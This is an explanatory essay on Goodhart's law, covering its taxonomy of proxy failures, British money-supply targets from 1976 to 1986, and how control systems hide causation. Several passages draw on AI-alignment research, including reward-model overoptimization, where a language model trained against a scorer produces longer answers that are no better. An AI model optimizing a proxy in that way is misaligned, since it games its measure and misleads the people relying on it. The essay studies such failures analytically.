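# How aiming at a quantity changes the system that produces it

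## What it means for a target to change the system

A target is a value or direction for a quantity that someone acts to bring about, such as two per cent inflation, better exam results or fewer infections. These efforts often move the quantity as intended, but they can also change the process that produces it. An indicator may then stop being informative, or an outcome may become more likely because people tried to prevent it. The best-known statement about such effects is Goodhart's law, which the British economist Charles Goodhart formulated in 1975 about monetary policy. Other writers have since applied it to schools, hospitals, universities and machine learning.

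The law usually applies to targets set on a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for the outcome someone cares about, as an exam mark stands in for learning. People use proxies when the outcome is slow, expensive or impossible to measure, and they choose one that has correlated with the outcome in the past. That correlation may not continue once someone tries to change the proxy.

### Goodhart's sentence and its relatives

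Goodhart told a conference in Sydney that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." He was talking about the measures of the money stock that central banks had started using to guide policy. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls the remark a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis, and writes that he never expected people to use it seriously.

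The wording that most people now know comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997), who wrote in *'Improving ratings'*, a paper on the auditing of British universities, that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". She was drawing on Hoskin (1996), who wrote in *The 'awful idea of accountability'* that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure".

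The two sentences make different claims. Goodhart's is about a regularity, meaning a relationship between two quantities observed while nobody was using it to steer anything, whereas Strathern's is about a single measure. Goodhart also wrote "tend to", while Strathern allowed no exceptions. Her sentence covers cases where the target is the outcome people care about. Goodhart's may not, because in those cases there may be no second quantity for the relationship to hold with.

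Two other statements from the same years often appear beside these. Campbell's law, named after the American social scientist Donald Campbell, holds that the more people rely on a quantitative social indicator for decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the social process it is meant to monitor. In the Lucas critique, published in 1976, the economist Robert Lucas argued that relationships estimated under one policy are a poor guide to forecasting the effects of another, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026), a theoretical paper on scored reports, groups Goodhart with Lucas because in both cases behaviour shifts once people know the measure or the policy. Goodhart thinks his law contains the core of the Lucas critique and is somewhat more general, because the authorities change their behaviour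 too. Having set a target, they want to show that they met it, and they may ignore manipulation of the number when they notice it.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

In a 2017 blog post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, the AI-safety researcher Scott Garrabrant argued that Goodhart's law covers at least four different mechanisms, and he illustrated each with basketball. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gave simple models of the mechanisms. In these models, a "regulator", meaning whoever sets the target, cannot act on the outcome directly and acts on a proxy instead, for example by accepting only cases whose proxy is above some threshold.

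The mechanism they call regressional arises whenever the proxy is imperfect. Suppose that a test score is the sum of a person's ability and that person's luck on the day:

score = ability + luck

Express both as distances from the average, so that each has a mean of zero. Let them be independent of one another, let both follow the normal distribution (the bell curve), and give them the same variance, so that luck spreads scores out as much as ability does. Now someone scores 4. How able should one expect that person to be? Ability and luck are statistically interchangeable here, so neither has the better claim to the four points, and the expected split is even: 2 points of ability and 2 of luck. For independent normal variables with means of zero the general rule is

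expected ability = score × variance of ability / (variance of ability + variance of luck)

and equal variances make the fraction one half. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, derive a more general form of this fraction, which also allows ability and luck to be correlated, for the average person above a very high cut-off.

The score predictably overstates ability, but choosing the top scorer is still the right choice. A person who scores 4 has an expected ability of 2, while a person who scores 3 has an expected ability of 1.5. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of rational agents, treats this as the easiest of the four mechanisms to overcome, because Bayes's rule supplies the correction. In the example, that means halving the score. Garrabrant calls this mechanism the most benign of the four and also the hardest to avoid.

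That result depends partly on the errors following a bell curve. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, compares normal errors with heavy-tailed ones, in which very large errors are rare but not vanishingly rare. With normal errors, the paper finds only a very weak effect. When the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the outcome has, the proxy and the outcome become negatively correlated among the top values of the proxy. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a still worse case, in which large errors fall mostly on items that have little of the outcome. The average outcome across all items is 1, and the lowest possible is 0. As the cut-off on the proxy rises, the average outcome among the selected items falls toward 0, so choosing at random would give a better average outcome than selecting very strictly.

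Extremal failure also requires only selection. Height correlates with basketball ability over the ordinary range, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, owed his height to a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways this can happen. The assumed relationship may always have been a simplification, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve, with an error too small to notice until selection moved far along the line. Or the relationship may change past some point. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so its readings no longer track damage as they did in weaker winds. Halving the score fixes neither problem, because that correction was derived from the ordinary range. Garrabrant suggests picking an option with a high proxy value that is still within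 the familiar range.

None of this has changed anyone's ability, luck or height. The selector has only looked at a different part of the same population. Without the selection, each test-taker would still have had the score and ability they have now.

Causal failure is different because it arises from intervening on a variable, not just observing it. In *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, Mateusz describes an intervention as setting a variable to a fixed value, regardless of the value its ordinary causes would have given it. In the test example, a person observed to score 4 has an expected ability of 2. If we instead pick a person at random and write a 4 on their record, their expected ability is 0, the average, because writing down a score doesn't change ability. Statisticians write the first quantity as E[ability | score = 4] and the second as E[ability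 | do(score = 4)]. The old data on scores and ability give the right answer only when we select people by their scores, not when we set the scores ourselves.

Garrabrant gives the example of a person who notices that good basketball players are tall and takes up basketball to become taller. Manheim and Garrabrant describe three places where a regulator might intervene. The first is a shared cause of the proxy and the outcome. Two tests may correlate because both draw on a general skill at taking tests. If a teacher drills that skill, both scores may rise, but the remaining correlation between them comes from other factors and is probably weaker. The second is a step between the outcome and the proxy. For example, learning leads to answers on a page, which lead to a mark, and someone may intervene by supplying the answers. The third and crudest is the proxy itself, as when the teacher alters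 the grades.

Their remaining example involves no cheating or foolishness. An engineer uses a good model of local wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, builds a great many of them, and the windmills slow the wind. Manheim and Garrabrant conclude that causal failure can happen even when the relationships are correctly understood. Mateusz holds that every Goodhart problem comes from misunderstanding causal relationships, and that strictly speaking an intervention cannot change a causal structure. If it seems to, the diagram left out something the relationship depended on. The disagreement is smaller than it looks. The engineer understood the wind as it was, but the model had no term for windmills, since there had been none. When we say that a target changed the system, we mean that the old relationship held under certain conditions, one of which was that nobody was intervening, and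 that this condition no longer holds.

Adversarial failure involves other people with their own aims. If scouts choose players by height, aspiring players may lie about their height. Manheim and Garrabrant divide the category according to whether the regulator has offered an incentive. If there is no incentive, an agent who knows which proxy the regulator will use can still make the cases that suit the agent score highly on it, and they see this as the mechanism closest to Campbell's law. When the regulator does offer an incentive, people call the result a cobra effect, after a story about colonial India in which the British authorities paid for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to kill them. Much adversarial failure is gaming, which means improving the recorded number without improving what it was meant to record. Gaming depends on people knowing the proxy, which is why Garrabrant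 mentions keeping it secret as a partial defence, at least against opponents of ordinary intelligence.

### Is the taxonomy too broad?

Critics object that this scheme is too broad, and their best example is the regressional type. A score of 4 meant an expected ability of 2 before anyone used scores for selection, and it means the same afterwards, so no regularity has collapsed. If the law covers this case, it amounts to little more than the obvious point that people who optimise an imperfect proxy get imperfect results.

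Among people who all scored very high, the correlation between score and ability is lower than in the whole population. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that, for normal distributions, it falls toward zero as the cut-off rises. This happens because the scores in such a group hardly differ from one another. The group's average ability still rises with the cut-off in this case, so they call it the "benign" Goodhart's law.

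Manheim and Garrabrant, who originated the taxonomy, concede much of this. They write in a footnote that their categories do not match what Goodhart, Campbell and Lucas originally discussed, and Garrabrant regards the adversarial type as the main mechanism behind Goodhart's own observation. Critics also find the adversarial type too broad to be very useful, since it covers cases as different as lying about height and breeding snakes for profit. They point out that its definition refers to agents, while the definitions of the other types refer to statistics.

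The types are also hard to separate in practice. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models trained against an automatic scorer, treats causal failure as a generalisation of the regressional kind. In its example, a scorer favours long answers because informativeness makes answers both longer and better. Selecting by that scorer then yields longer answers that are no better. Garrabrant's test would classify the example differently. On his account, causal failure occurs when something other than informativeness makes the answers long. Only sampling cases with a high proxy value (here, long answers) does not cause it, because answers that are long for the usual reason are also more informative on average.

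The critics seem right that selection error should not be called Goodhart's law, but it still matters here because an observer can easily mistake it for the other kinds of failure. Suppose a manager hires the ten best scorers, finds them less impressive than their scores, and concludes that they gamed the test. Perhaps they did, but some disappointment would be expected even if every one of them was honest, because the highest scores tend to be partly luck.

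### Three claims that people run together

People who invoke Goodhart's law may mean that a proxy stops tracking its outcome when someone tries to change the proxy. They may also mean that aiming at an outcome makes it more likely, or that aiming to avoid an outcome makes it more likely. An avoidance target is the aim of keeping a feared outcome low or absent. It backfires when acting to prevent the outcome makes it more likely than it would have been otherwise.

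The confusion comes partly from the cobra story, in which three things happen at once. The authorities got more dead cobras, as they wanted, the number of dead cobras stopped being a guide to progress against snakes, and the snakes multiplied. (Manheim and Garrabrant call the history "supposed".) A reader who knows the law mainly through this story could easily think that the three always happen together.

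A proxy can diverge from its outcome while the outcome improves. Manheim and Garrabrant say that when a teacher drills test-taking, the result need not be worse than if the teacher had done nothing, but further drilling may achieve less. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper on the risks of advanced AI, explains that a positive correlation between a proxy and an outcome does not establish that the policy that maximises the proxy will also maximise the outcome. It adds that this does not mean every proxy becomes harmful or that pushing harder always makes things worse. Aiming at an outcome can also backfire without a proxy, as when a person aims at sleep itself and lies awake because of trying.

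The claims also require different evidence. Showing that a proxy no longer tracks its outcome requires an independent measure of the outcome and a comparison of how closely the two moved together before and after the target was set. Showing that aiming raised or lowered an outcome requires comparing the outcome with and without the aim, and its correlation with any proxy is irrelevant. For example, a hospital's waiting-time figures could become useless as a guide to care in the same year that care improved.

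Aiming at a quantity sometimes affects the outcome through what people believe. Reflexivity is the general name for a two-way dependence in which beliefs about a system depend on the system and also change it. A prediction is self-fulfilling if people's reactions to it make it true, and self-defeating if their reactions make it false.

### Targets on the outcome itself

Dan Davies, who writes on economics and management, thinks the popular version of Goodhart's law has turned a precise technical point into a general complaint about targets. In *goodhart as epistemologist* he argues that Goodhart was warning against policy that steers by proxies for the "internal states of complex systems", which nobody can observe directly. The warning does not apply when the target is the thing one cares about. In one of Davies's examples, a thermostat aims at the temperature it measures, and temperature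 remains a good measure. In the other, the number of smallpox infections is a very good indicator of progress for someone who wants to eliminate the disease, however complicated the ecology and society around it. He advises aiming at the outcome itself rather than at something one believes to be related to it. He thinks rejecting targets altogether comes close to rejecting any feedback from results to action.

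This is hard to fault as a reading of Goodhart's sentence. A regularity connects two quantities. The one that failed the central banks connected an intermediate quantity to the outcome, and if the target is the outcome itself, that connection is no longer involved.

Mateusz draws a chain in which an intervention affects an outcome and the outcome affects a measurement, because people mostly know an outcome only through some record of it. A health ministry, for example, knows about infections through a count of reported cases, and a case enters the count only if someone meets the patient, recognises the disease and files a report. The count is therefore also a proxy, though a much closer one than most. Suppose the ministry begins to judge districts by their counts. A district officer can lower the count by vaccinating people or by recording doubtful rashes as chickenpox. If enough officers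 do the latter, reports and infections no longer move together as they did before, and a statistical regularity has collapsed under pressure for control.

Records can be wrong even about whether somebody is alive. One of Mateusz's examples is the "blue zones", regions famous for how long their inhabitants live. More recent evidence suggests that poor record-keeping and the fraud it made possible account for many of the centenarians reported there.

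Davies would presumably call the dishonest officer's behavior gaming, which he describes as a much more general and complicated problem than the one Goodhart named, and he says that aiming at the outcome does not guarantee success. The smallpox example is protected in good part by the nature of the disease. The rash is conspicuous, and a patient whom an officer leaves out of the count can infect others, so a concealed case tends to lead to several more that somebody else can find. False reports about most outcomes are harder to discover. Aiming at the outcome is therefore sound advice for choosing between numbers, because it avoids relying on a proxy that may stop tracking the outcome, but the record of the outcome can still be false.

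The argument also does not apply to backfire. Someone trying to fall asleep is aiming at the outcome itself, and no dishonest officer is involved.

### When a goal accompanies a result without causing it

When an organisation announces a goal and then reaches it, the goal may not be the reason. Several ordinary things could have produced the same result.

The goal and the result may have a common cause. Well-run firms may both set ambitious targets and do well, so a comparison of firms would link ambitious targets to success even if the targets contributed nothing. Because the comparison only observes firms that already had such targets, it doesn't show what would happen if a badly run firm copied them, just as the height of basketball players doesn't show that taking up basketball makes people taller.

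People also set goals when success is already likely. A sales manager who knows that three large orders are about to arrive can announce a record quarter as the goal with some confidence. The goal is then closer to a forecast, and such goals will usually be met whether or not anyone acts on them.

Regression to the mean is the tendency of unusually high or low values to be followed by more ordinary ones without any cause acting on them. In the test-score example, someone who scored 4 has an expected ability of 2, so their expected score on a second test, with the same ability and fresh luck, is also 2. Someone who scored 4 below the average can expect to score 2 below it next time. If a school sets improvement targets for all the pupils who did very badly this year, they will probably improve as a group next year, by about half the distance to the average if luck matters as much as it does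 in the example, but they would have done so without the targets. Because people tend to set targets after a bad year, regression to the mean generally makes targets look more effective than they are. Garrabrant counts it as an instance of regressional Goodhart, and the arithmetic is the same.

With avoidance targets, the bias can also run the other way. People take precautions where they see danger, so precautions often correlate with the harm they are meant to prevent. In a well-known case that Mateusz mentions, people who drank a little appeared healthier than people who did not drink at all, but the apparent benefit faded once researchers accounted for the many abstainers with a history of alcohol abuse. Someone relying on the raw comparison could have wrongly concluded that avoiding alcohol backfires by harming health.

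All these possibilities leave open what would have happened to the outcome if nobody had set the target. This counterfactual question should be asked of any target, and comparing the outcome before and after does not answer it. Even the cobra story does not answer it. In the usual telling, there were more cobras than before the reward, but the number might have been growing anyway.

Nobody can observe the same town or pupil both with and without a target, so every answer relies on a substitute for the missing case. In a randomised trial, researchers assign the target at random, so who receives it doesn't depend on common causes or prior chances of success, and regression to the mean affects both groups alike. In a natural experiment, circumstances rather than researchers gave a target to one group and not to a similar one, and the comparison is only as good as the similarity between the groups.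 For a single event with no comparison group, such as the failure of one bank, the best researchers can do is trace the steps from the aim to the outcome and ask whether each would have happened anyway.

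## British money supply targets, 1976 to 1986

In 1976 the British government began to announce targets for how fast the country's stock of money should grow. Ministers wanted to lower inflation, and they chose to target money because it had moved fairly predictably with total incomes in the past. In 1986 the Governor of the Bank of England, which ran monetary policy jointly with the Treasury, conceded that this relationship had changed unpredictably. The episode is the standard example of Goodhart's law, although Goodhart made his remark in 1975, a year before the targets began.

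### Why money looked like a lever

The main target was for sterling M3 (£M3), which is notes and coin plus the sterling deposits that British residents hold at banks in the UK. It is a measure of broad money because it includes savings and the large "wholesale" deposits that companies place at market interest rates. Narrow money, or M1, consists mainly of cash and current accounts, which people use to make payments.

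Velocity is nominal income divided by the stock of money. Nominal income is the country's total income at current prices, so it rises when output rises and also when prices do. It follows from the definition that money multiplied by velocity equals nominal income, and for small changes the growth rates roughly add up:

growth of nominal income ≈ growth of money + growth of velocity

If money grows 12% and velocity falls 4%, nominal income grows about 8% (more precisely 7.5%, because 1.12 × 0.96 = 1.075). If output grows 3% in the same year, prices rise by about 5%.

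Nominal income equals the money supply times velocity by definition, so the equation cannot show that money drives income. It helps a government only if velocity is predictable. If velocity reliably rises 1% a year, a government that wants nominal income to grow 8% can aim for 7% money growth.

Around 1970 velocity seemed predictable. Goodhart and Andrew Crockett asked in 1970 whether money was a leading indicator of output and prices, and their first results suggested quite a stable relationship, according to *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018). Fforde, an adviser to the Governor, recalled in his 1982 paper *Setting monetary objectives* that this appealed to officials because interest rates are a poor guide to how tight policy is when inflation is high and volatile, and the growth of money relative to income seemed a better one. The research also suggested that moderate changes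 in interest rates would control M3, so the Bank could give up its direct limits on lending.

### The equations that failed after 1971

In September 1971 the Bank of England gave up its ceilings on bank lending, in a reform called Competition and Credit Control. The big banks also ended their agreement on interest rates. They began to bid against each other for wholesale deposits and to issue certificates of deposit, which are tradable receipts for them.

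Hacche, in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, a Bank research paper of 1974, checked whether the old relationship had survived. His equations predict how much money people will hold from real income (Y), the price level (P), the interest rate on other assets (r) and the money they held in the previous quarter. In simplified form:

log M = constant + b₁ log Y + b₂ log P + b₃ log(1 + r) + g log(M in the previous quarter)

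The last term is there because people adjust their holdings gradually. Hacche's estimate of g for M3 was 0.64, which means people closed about 36% of the gap between actual and desired holdings each quarter.

He fitted the equations to data from late 1963 to the third quarter of 1971 and used them to predict the next ten quarters. M3 grew faster than predicted in nine of the ten, and in eight the error was more than twice the equation's standard error. If the equation had still been valid, errors that large should have occurred in about one quarter in twenty. The M1 equation had errors of that size in only two quarters.

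Hacche argued that companies held more large deposits because banks now paid competitive rates on them. This fits the growth figures from the third quarter of 1971 to the first quarter of 1974, when M3 grew by about 75% and M1, which excludes those deposits, grew by about 20%. When he extended the data to the end of 1972 and added the interest rate on certificates of deposit to his equation, that rate had a clear effect. But the other coefficients also changed, and he concluded that the rate did not fully account for the errors. Two academic economists, Artis and Lewis, had proposed instead that there was more money than people wanted to hold. Hacche objected that there was no such excess in M1.

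*Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984), which reprints the paper behind Goodhart's law, is about the troubles of this 1971 system. There may have been little "pressure for control purposes" by then. Batini and Nelson (2005) argue in *The U.K.'s Rocky Road to Stability* that between 1971 and 1973 the authorities mainly wanted to stimulate the economy and allowed money to grow fast.

By 1973 the Bank of England was trying to slow money growth. Between December 1972 and December 1973 it raised the special deposits that banks had to lodge with it from 1% to 5% of their main sterling liabilities. The banks bid harder for deposits instead of lending less. When market interest rates rose above overdraft rates, as they sometimes did, a large company could borrow on overdraft, redeposit the money and keep the difference. This "round tripping" added to M3 without anyone spending more. In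 a 1982 review, *The supplementary special deposits scheme*, the Bank acknowledged that its attempts to curb money growth may have made both the bidding for deposits and the round tripping more common.

### From private aims to a published plan

The Treasury and the Bank nevertheless worked to undisclosed money targets from 1973. Fforde writes that economists could easily blame a single reform for the equations' failure, and so expected M3 to become reliable again. M3's accounting link to government borrowing also made it convenient for planning. Supporters of broad money could also point out that M3 had surged before inflation passed 20% in 1975, while narrow money had been a much weaker warning. Fforde attributes much of that inflation to energy prices and the partial indexing of wages.

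In July 1976, during a run on the pound, the Chancellor, Denis Healey, announced that money should grow by about 12% over the financial year. In December, while agreeing a loan from the International Monetary Fund, he gave a range of 9% to 13% for £M3. He later wrote that he had published the targets "largely to placate the financial markets". Hotson (2010), a former Bank of England economist, stresses in *British Monetary Targets, 1976 to 1987* that the targets never rested on a working equation. In 1977 two of the Bank's researchers reported internally that they could find no obvious single equation for M3.

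The Conservative government elected in 1979 gave the targets a larger role. It raised the Bank's lending rate to 17% that November, and in March 1980 it published the Medium-Term Financial Strategy. The strategy set a range for £M3 growth of 7% to 11% for the first year, with both limits falling by one percentage point a year to reach 4% and 8% in 1983–84.

### How the corset changed the number

Besides interest rates, the Bank used the supplementary special deposits scheme, known as the corset. It imposed the scheme three times: for about fourteen months from December 1973, about nine months from November 1976, and two years from June 1978.

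The corset limited how fast each bank's interest-bearing deposits could grow. In the later versions, a bank that exceeded the limit had to place an interest-free deposit with the Bank of England equal to 5% of any excess up to 3%, 25% of the excess between 3% and 5%, and 50% of anything beyond that. If a bank already in the top band took in another £100 at 12% interest, it had to place £50 with the Bank, so it paid £12 a year for the use of the other £50, an effective rate of 24%. Few borrowers would pay enough to make that worthwhile.

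But borrowers still wanted loans, and other companies still had money to lend. Suppose a manufacturer wants £1 million and a retailer has £1 million to spare. Normally the retailer deposits the money at a bank, and the bank lends it to the manufacturer. The deposit counts towards £M3 and uses up some of the bank's allowance under the corset. Instead, the manufacturer can issue a bill, a written promise to pay on a date a few months away. The bank guarantees the bill for a fee, and the retailer buys it as a safe short-term asset that serves it much as a deposit would. Because the bank takes no deposit, £M3 is £1 million lower than it would otherwise have been, even though the manufacturer can spend just as much.

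Banks also had a reason to act before the limits took effect, because a bank that had already expanded would start from a higher base. In February 1978, a minister answering for the Chancellor warned that the corset might return without notice and with a base period from before the announcement (Hansard, 1978). It returned in June, and the Bank based the limits on deposits held between November 1977 and April 1978.

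In October 1979 the government abolished exchange controls, which had restricted moving money abroad. The retailer and the manufacturer could now both deal with a bank overseas, whose deposits were outside £M3 and the corset. The Bank of England ended the corset in June 1980. Business then returned to British banks' books, and annual growth in £M3 rose to around 20%. Batini and Nelson consider that figure misleading about monetary conditions in 1980, because it partly reflected the return of lending that the corset had kept out of the count. The earlier figures had been too low for the same reason. The Bank maintained that the corset had largely succeeded in containing wholesale deposits. That is compatible with these distortions in £M3, since those were the deposits on which banks had to pay penalties.

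### Missed targets and falling inflation

Robin Leigh-Pemberton, the Governor of the Bank of England, called the authorities' record in setting and meeting the targets "less than impressive" in a lecture at Loughborough University on 22 October 1986 (*Financial change and broad money*). £M3 had met only two of the last six annual targets, and it met the one for 1982–83 only because the government had first raised the range. The 1980 strategy had implied 5% to 9% for that year, and the Bank of England's *Operation of monetary policy* (1982) gives the new range as 8% to 12%.

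Velocity had risen fairly consistently from the end of the war until 1979, apart from a sharp interruption in 1971–73. Since 1980 the velocity of broad money had fallen by an average of 4% a year, and the velocity of £M3 was falling at an increasing rate. Inflation had nevertheless fallen from a peak of over 20% to about 3%. The Governor acknowledged that weak commodity prices, which he did not expect to last, explained part of the recent fall, and that inflation had also slowed in other major countries.

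How could money overshoot while inflation fell? According to Batini and Nelson, the Treasury assumed in 1980 that the velocity of £M3 would rise by about 1.25% a year. With money growing at 9%, the middle of the first range in the strategy, nominal income should then have grown by about 10%. If velocity falls 4% instead, the same 9% gives income growth of only about 5%. To get the 10% it expected, the government would have needed money growth of about 14%, well above the top of its range. An overshoot was therefore compatible with a tight policy, and hitting the target could have meant a much harsher squeeze than anyone had planned. (This assumes that velocity would have fallen just as much if money had grown more slowly.)

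Within months, officials began to fear that squeeze. The pound was very strong and industry was in a steep recession, so they cut the lending rate from 17% to 16% in July 1980, to 14% in November and to 12% in March 1981, even though £M3 had been above its target range throughout the summer and autumn.

The target may still have helped to lower inflation. Fforde argues that it let ministers commit to a painful policy without saying what they expected to happen to output and jobs, which the public might not have accepted. If he is right, the target worked partly as a political commitment, which did not require a stable link between money and income. Any effect on inflation is hard to test because inflation was also falling in countries with different policies.

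### What broke the relationship

The Governor put the fall in velocity down mainly to financial change. Once the controls had gone, banks were free to expand. They were also losing their best corporate customers to the bond markets, so they moved into mortgages. Until then, building societies, the traditional home lenders, had rationed these loans. Household debt rose from around 40% of annual income at the end of the 1970s to almost 70%. Lenders competed for deposits to fund this lending. The share of the big London banks' deposits that paid no interest or sat in ordinary seven-day accounts fell from 71% in 1980 to 41% in 1985.

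Changes like these can raise the stock of money without a matching rise in spending. If a company borrows £1 million because credit has become cheap and keeps it on deposit at a good rate, £M3 rises by £1 million but the company's spending does not. The Governor reported that companies and non-bank financial institutions accounted, in nearly equal parts, for the whole fall in the velocity of £M3. He also thought interest rates mattered. They had been below inflation for periods in the 1970s and were well above it after 1980, which made deposits more attractive.

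The timing supports the governor's view that circumstances made the targets fail, although he had a motive to prefer that explanation. Hacche's equations broke down before the government published a target, and mostly before the internal targets could have had much effect. Velocity then rose again during the first years of published targets and began to fall when the controls ended. The velocity evidence is weaker than it looks, because the corset kept some money out of the measured money supply in the late 1970s and so made velocity look higher than it would have been.

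Narrow money provides a better check. M1 was not a target until the government included it in the range for 1982–83, and Hotson reports that the equations for M1 had held up reasonably well in the 1970s. In the 1980s banks began paying interest on current accounts, and those equations failed too. The economist who updated them in 1982 concluded that they had become "useless for policy". Financial change was apparently enough to break the equations for a measure that had been under little or no pressure from a target.

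The Governor also noted that Germany and Switzerland had been more successful with their targets, perhaps because their banks had long offered every kind of financial service, so deregulation had less to disrupt. The comparison is imperfect because the Swiss targeted narrow money. At most, it suggests that a target does not always destroy the relationship it relies on.

Targeting contributed to the fall in velocity. The corset distorted £M3 in both directions, and its removal inflated the figures for some months, but a single correction cannot explain a fall that lasted six years. The government also raised interest rates partly because £M3 was growing too fast, and high rates drew money into the deposits it was trying to limit. Any government determined to reduce inflation would probably have raised rates, so only part of this effect is due to the target.

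Officials' reliance on the relationship also helped indirectly to destroy it. The research of 1970 helped to persuade them that they could manage money through interest rates alone, which encouraged them to remove the lending limits under which the relationship had held. Yet by Fforde's account they already wanted to remove the limits, which were becoming less effective and restricted competition. The government also had more than one reason to abolish exchange controls. Hotson says one was to hold down a pound that tight money and North Sea oil had pushed up, but some of the new ministers favoured abolition in any case. Most of the collapse after 1980 would probably have happened without a money target. The clearest damage from targeting was to the accuracy of the £M3 figures while the corset was in use and just after.

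Monetarists, who believe that controlling money is the way to control inflation, reply that Britain never firmly pursued its targets. Batini and Nelson point out that soon after announcing them the government cut interest rates sharply to hold down the pound, and that until 1979 it relied mainly on wage restraint against inflation. Hotson, who is not a monetarist, confirms that there was no rule for how far to raise interest rates if £M3 overshot. The commitment was certainly intermittent, but the monetarists overstate their case a little, since in the autumn of 1977 the government let the pound rise because holding it down conflicted with the money target.

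If the monetarists are right, the British experience is poor evidence against money targets. It is then also poor evidence for Goodhart's law, because the relationship collapsed under rather little pressure. Batini and Nelson would have preferred to steer by the monetary base, which is mostly cash. On their adjusted figures, its growth fell from 12% to below 1% between 1980 and 1982, correctly indicating that policy was tight. But the government had no target for the base in those years, so this does not show that the base would have remained a good guide if the Bank had tried to control it.

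## Inflation targets, and why successful control hides cause and effect

New Zealand set a target for inflation itself in 1990, and Britain followed in 1992. An inflation target does not need a stable link between money and incomes, so it avoids the weakness that made the British money targets fail. But it can make the effects of policy hard to see. If a central bank keeps inflation steady, the statistics will show little connection between inflation and whatever the bank does to control it. Similarly, if a thermostat keeps a room at a steady temperature, records will show little connection between the temperature and how much the heating runs.

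### A heater with no visible effect

Suppose a thermostat holds a room at exactly 20 degrees, and the only influences on the room are the heater and the weather:

room temperature = outdoor temperature + warming from the heater

Suppose a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees. When it is 10 degrees outside, the heater adds 10 degrees, and when it is 0 degrees outside, it adds 20. A plot of room temperature against heating is a flat line, even though each unit of heating warms the room by a degree. Heating has a perfect negative correlation with the outdoor temperature, which the thermostat doesn't measure. Someone who knew nothing about heaters might conclude that cold weather makes them burn fuel and that they don't warm the room.

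Economists call this Friedman's thermostat, after the American monetarist Milton Friedman. In a blog post quoted by The American Prospect, the economist Nick Rowe gives the example of a passenger watching a driver keep a constant speed on a hilly road. *Control and Correlation*, by Slime Mold Time Mold, points out that the passenger would see the accelerator and brake move with the slope of the road, while speed would seem unrelated to anything and therefore unimportant.

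Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, showed that this is a general feature of control systems. His simplest controller has two equations:

rate of change of O = k(R − P)

P = O + D

P is the quantity under control (the room temperature), R is the setting, O is the controller's output (the heating) and D is every other influence on P. The controller raises O while P is below R and lowers it while P is above R. Kennaway simulated a fast controller with a fixed R and a randomly wandering D. The correlation with P was 0.002 for O and 0.043 for D, both indistinguishable from zero in data of this kind, although O and D are the only causes of P. The correlation between D and O was −0.999, although D affects O only through P, which correlates with neither. Neither collecting more data nor making small changes to the parameters changes this pattern.

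The zero correlation between O and P follows from the first equation. If we measure everything from the setting, so that R = 0, the rate of change of O is −k times P. P therefore correlates with O only if O correlates with its own rate of change. Over a period in which the heating starts and ends at the same level, it must rise through each level in between as often as it falls through it, so its level carries no information about its direction. (In symbols, the integral of x times its rate of change is the change in x²/2, which is zero if x ends where it began.)

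Kennaway shows that even general measures of shared information can miss a causal connection when observations are too far apart. In an electrical circuit where voltage alone determines current, these measures fall toward zero once the gaps between observations are long compared with the time over which the voltage varies. Readers of Kennaway's earlier blog post, *Causality does not imply correlation*, had objected that correlation detects only straight-line relationships and that a more general measure would find the connection. They are right if the observations are close together. The result is discouraging for economics, where many figures appear only once a quarter.

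### When control is imperfect

Many controllers let the controlled quantity drift a little. For example, a cheaper thermostat might have its heater add 9 degrees for every degree by which the room falls short of 20. When it is 10 degrees outside, the room settles at 19 and the heater adds 9. When it is 0 degrees outside, the room settles at 18 and the heater adds 18. The observed relationship between heating and room temperature is no longer flat, but it has the wrong sign. More heating goes with a colder room because the heater adds the most heat when it is coldest outside.

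The Watt governor, which regulated steam engines, behaved this way. *Homeostasis and Causal Control* (Weinberger, 2025) points out that textbooks describe it as keeping an engine at constant speed, but their own equations imply that speed depends weakly on the load. Connecting another loom slowed the engine slightly, and the lower speed opened the steam valve wider. The governor could not hold the speed exactly constant, because it needed a change in speed to change the steam supply.

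The correlations also depend on how fast the controller responds. When Kennaway made the disturbances ten times faster than the controller could respond, the pattern of correlations changed. A controller that slow barely opposes them, so the room follows the weather. The near-perfect correlation between weather and heating therefore depends on good control. The correlation between O and P stayed at zero because that result comes from the way this controller accumulates past errors, not from how well it works. He expects a mixture of the two patterns when disturbances have intermediate speeds.

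An observer can in principle recover the heater's effect by measuring the weather and allowing for it, but the better the control, the more precise the measurements have to be. In another of Kennaway's simulations, an observer could measure disturbances that made up 90% of the variance of D. With complete measurement, the sum of the output and the measured disturbances would have correlated perfectly with P. The actual correlation was only 0.13, because the controller kept P's variation much smaller than that of the unmeasured disturbances.

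### What methods of causal inference assume

Statistical methods that infer causes from observational data usually assume that causal connections are not hidden in this way. The assumption, called faithfulness, is roughly that two variables are uncorrelated only when the layout of the causal connections requires it. Weinberger (2017), in *Faithfulness, Coordination and Causal Coincidences*, sets out the usual defence. A cause may act along two paths with opposite effects, but the effects cancel only if their strengths match exactly, which has probability zero if the strengths vary freely over a continuous range.

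Cartwright and Hoover objected that policymakers may try to make the effects cancel. In one example that Weinberger discusses, a city improves its roads, which leads people to drive faster and would cause more deaths, so the city hires enough police to keep deaths at their previous level. Better roads are then uncorrelated with deaths by design. Andersen (2013), in *When to Expect Violations of Causal Faithfulness and Why It Matters*, argued that evolved systems that maintain an equilibrium are also very likely to violate faithfulness. The cancellation doesn't have to be exact, because a very weak dependence and no dependence look the same in a sample of realistic size, as *When Dependence Disappears* explains.

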